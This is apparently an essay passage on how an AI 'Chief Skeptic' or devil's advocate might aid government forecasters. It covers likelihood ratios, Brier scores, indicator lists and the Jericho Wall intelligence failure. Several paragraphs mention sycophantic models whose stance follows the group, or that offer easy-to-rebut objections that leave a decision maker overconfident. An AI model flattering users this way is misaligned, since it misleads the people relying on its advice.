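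#### A proposed "Chief Skeptic"

*The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Woolley and McConnell of the US Army's staff college, proposes a more ambitious tool, an AI "Chief Skeptic" that would reject vague assurances, demand probabilities and keep asking whether a claim is true. It would use the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. Before the Iraq war, for example, the method would have made officials consider whether Saddam Hussein was bluffing about his weapons.

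This method suits forecasting better than devil's advocacy because it doesn't require choosing in advance which explanation to attack. Woolley and McConnell also want the AI to disagree selectively. But they don't test their proposal, and they illustrate it with famous failures such as the Challenger disaster and the Bay of Pigs. An AI sceptical enough to have prevented all of these might also have stopped many plans that worked. Judging the proposal would require knowing how often the AI objects to good plans as well as bad ones.

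### Whether an instruction to object solves the problem

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a study of groups choosing between job applicants, uses typical instructions for an AI devil's advocate. The model must identify the group's current favourite, choose a rival candidate and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words, without inventing facts or revealing what type of intervention it is making. If the group came to prefer the rival, the same instructions would have the model argue against that candidate. The model's position depends on what the group thinks, as a sycophantic assistant's does, but it takes the opposite side.

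Suppose the chief asks for three reasons why the rival will stay, and she considers each reason twice as probable if the rival will stay as if it will leave. Her probability of a withdrawal falls from 70% to 23%. If the AI would have found three such reasons whether or not the rival will stay, relying on them is the same mistake as trusting three reasons for a withdrawal. If 70% was right, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.43.

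The AI's objections can still be useful to a decision maker. One may contain a fact she didn't know, and she may learn something from how good the objections are, as she can with supporting arguments. But a sycophantic model might offer objections that are easy to rebut, which would leave her more confident than before.

A ministry could measure how informative the model's objections are. It would have the model argue against 100 forecasts, half of them right and half wrong, that were resolved after the model's training data ended. Analysts who didn't know the outcomes would then rate the objections. If they rated 60% of the objections to wrong forecasts as strong, and 50% of the objections to right ones, a strong objection would be only 1.2 times as likely when the forecast was wrong. A strong objection should then lower the chief's confidence in a forecast from 70% to about 66%.

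### What to request from an AI critic

The simplest thing the chief can ask for is the strongest case that the rival will stay. This is a good way to find arguments she has neglected, and finding such arguments may be why even sycophantic advice moderated people's choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. But the answer doesn't show her how much weight those arguments deserve, and it is as one-sided as the page she started with. She should at least read it alongside the strongest case for a withdrawal.

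A probability forecast supplies some of the missing information. It should come from a separate, neutral session, because a model playing the critic may give a number that suits its role. If the neutral forecast is 68%, the chief has good reason to remain near 70%, even after reading an eloquent case for the rival staying. If it is 45%, she should check the opposing case for what she has missed.

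The most useful addition is a list of evidence that would change the forecast. Hanauer and Connell describe a technique called "What If?", in which analysts imagine that an unexpected event has happened and work backward to the signs that would have preceded it. An AI could do the same for a rival that stays, and might suggest that the rival would probably build winter barracks near the border by April. Suppose the chief's analysts put the chance of this at 60% if the rival means to stay and 10% if it means to leave. Seeing barracks by April should then lower her forecast that the rival will leave from 70% to 28%, and seeing none should raise it to 84%.

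The chief's beliefs and her instructions to the AI can influence an objection, but not whether the barracks appear. The AI may still suggest poor signs, so analysts need to check that each one is more likely under one outcome than the other. They should also agree on the numbers in advance, because once the barracks are standing, someone who expects a withdrawal can easily decide that they were always meant as a bluff.

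Israel had the material for such a list before October 2023. Its intelligence services had obtained a detailed Hamas attack plan, which they called Jericho Wall, but officers dismissed it as aspirational. According to Hanauer and Connell, no one then ordered analysts to watch for signs that Hamas was putting the plan into practice. Sentries reported some of those signs anyway, including increasingly intense combat drills near the fence, and their superiors explained each one away.
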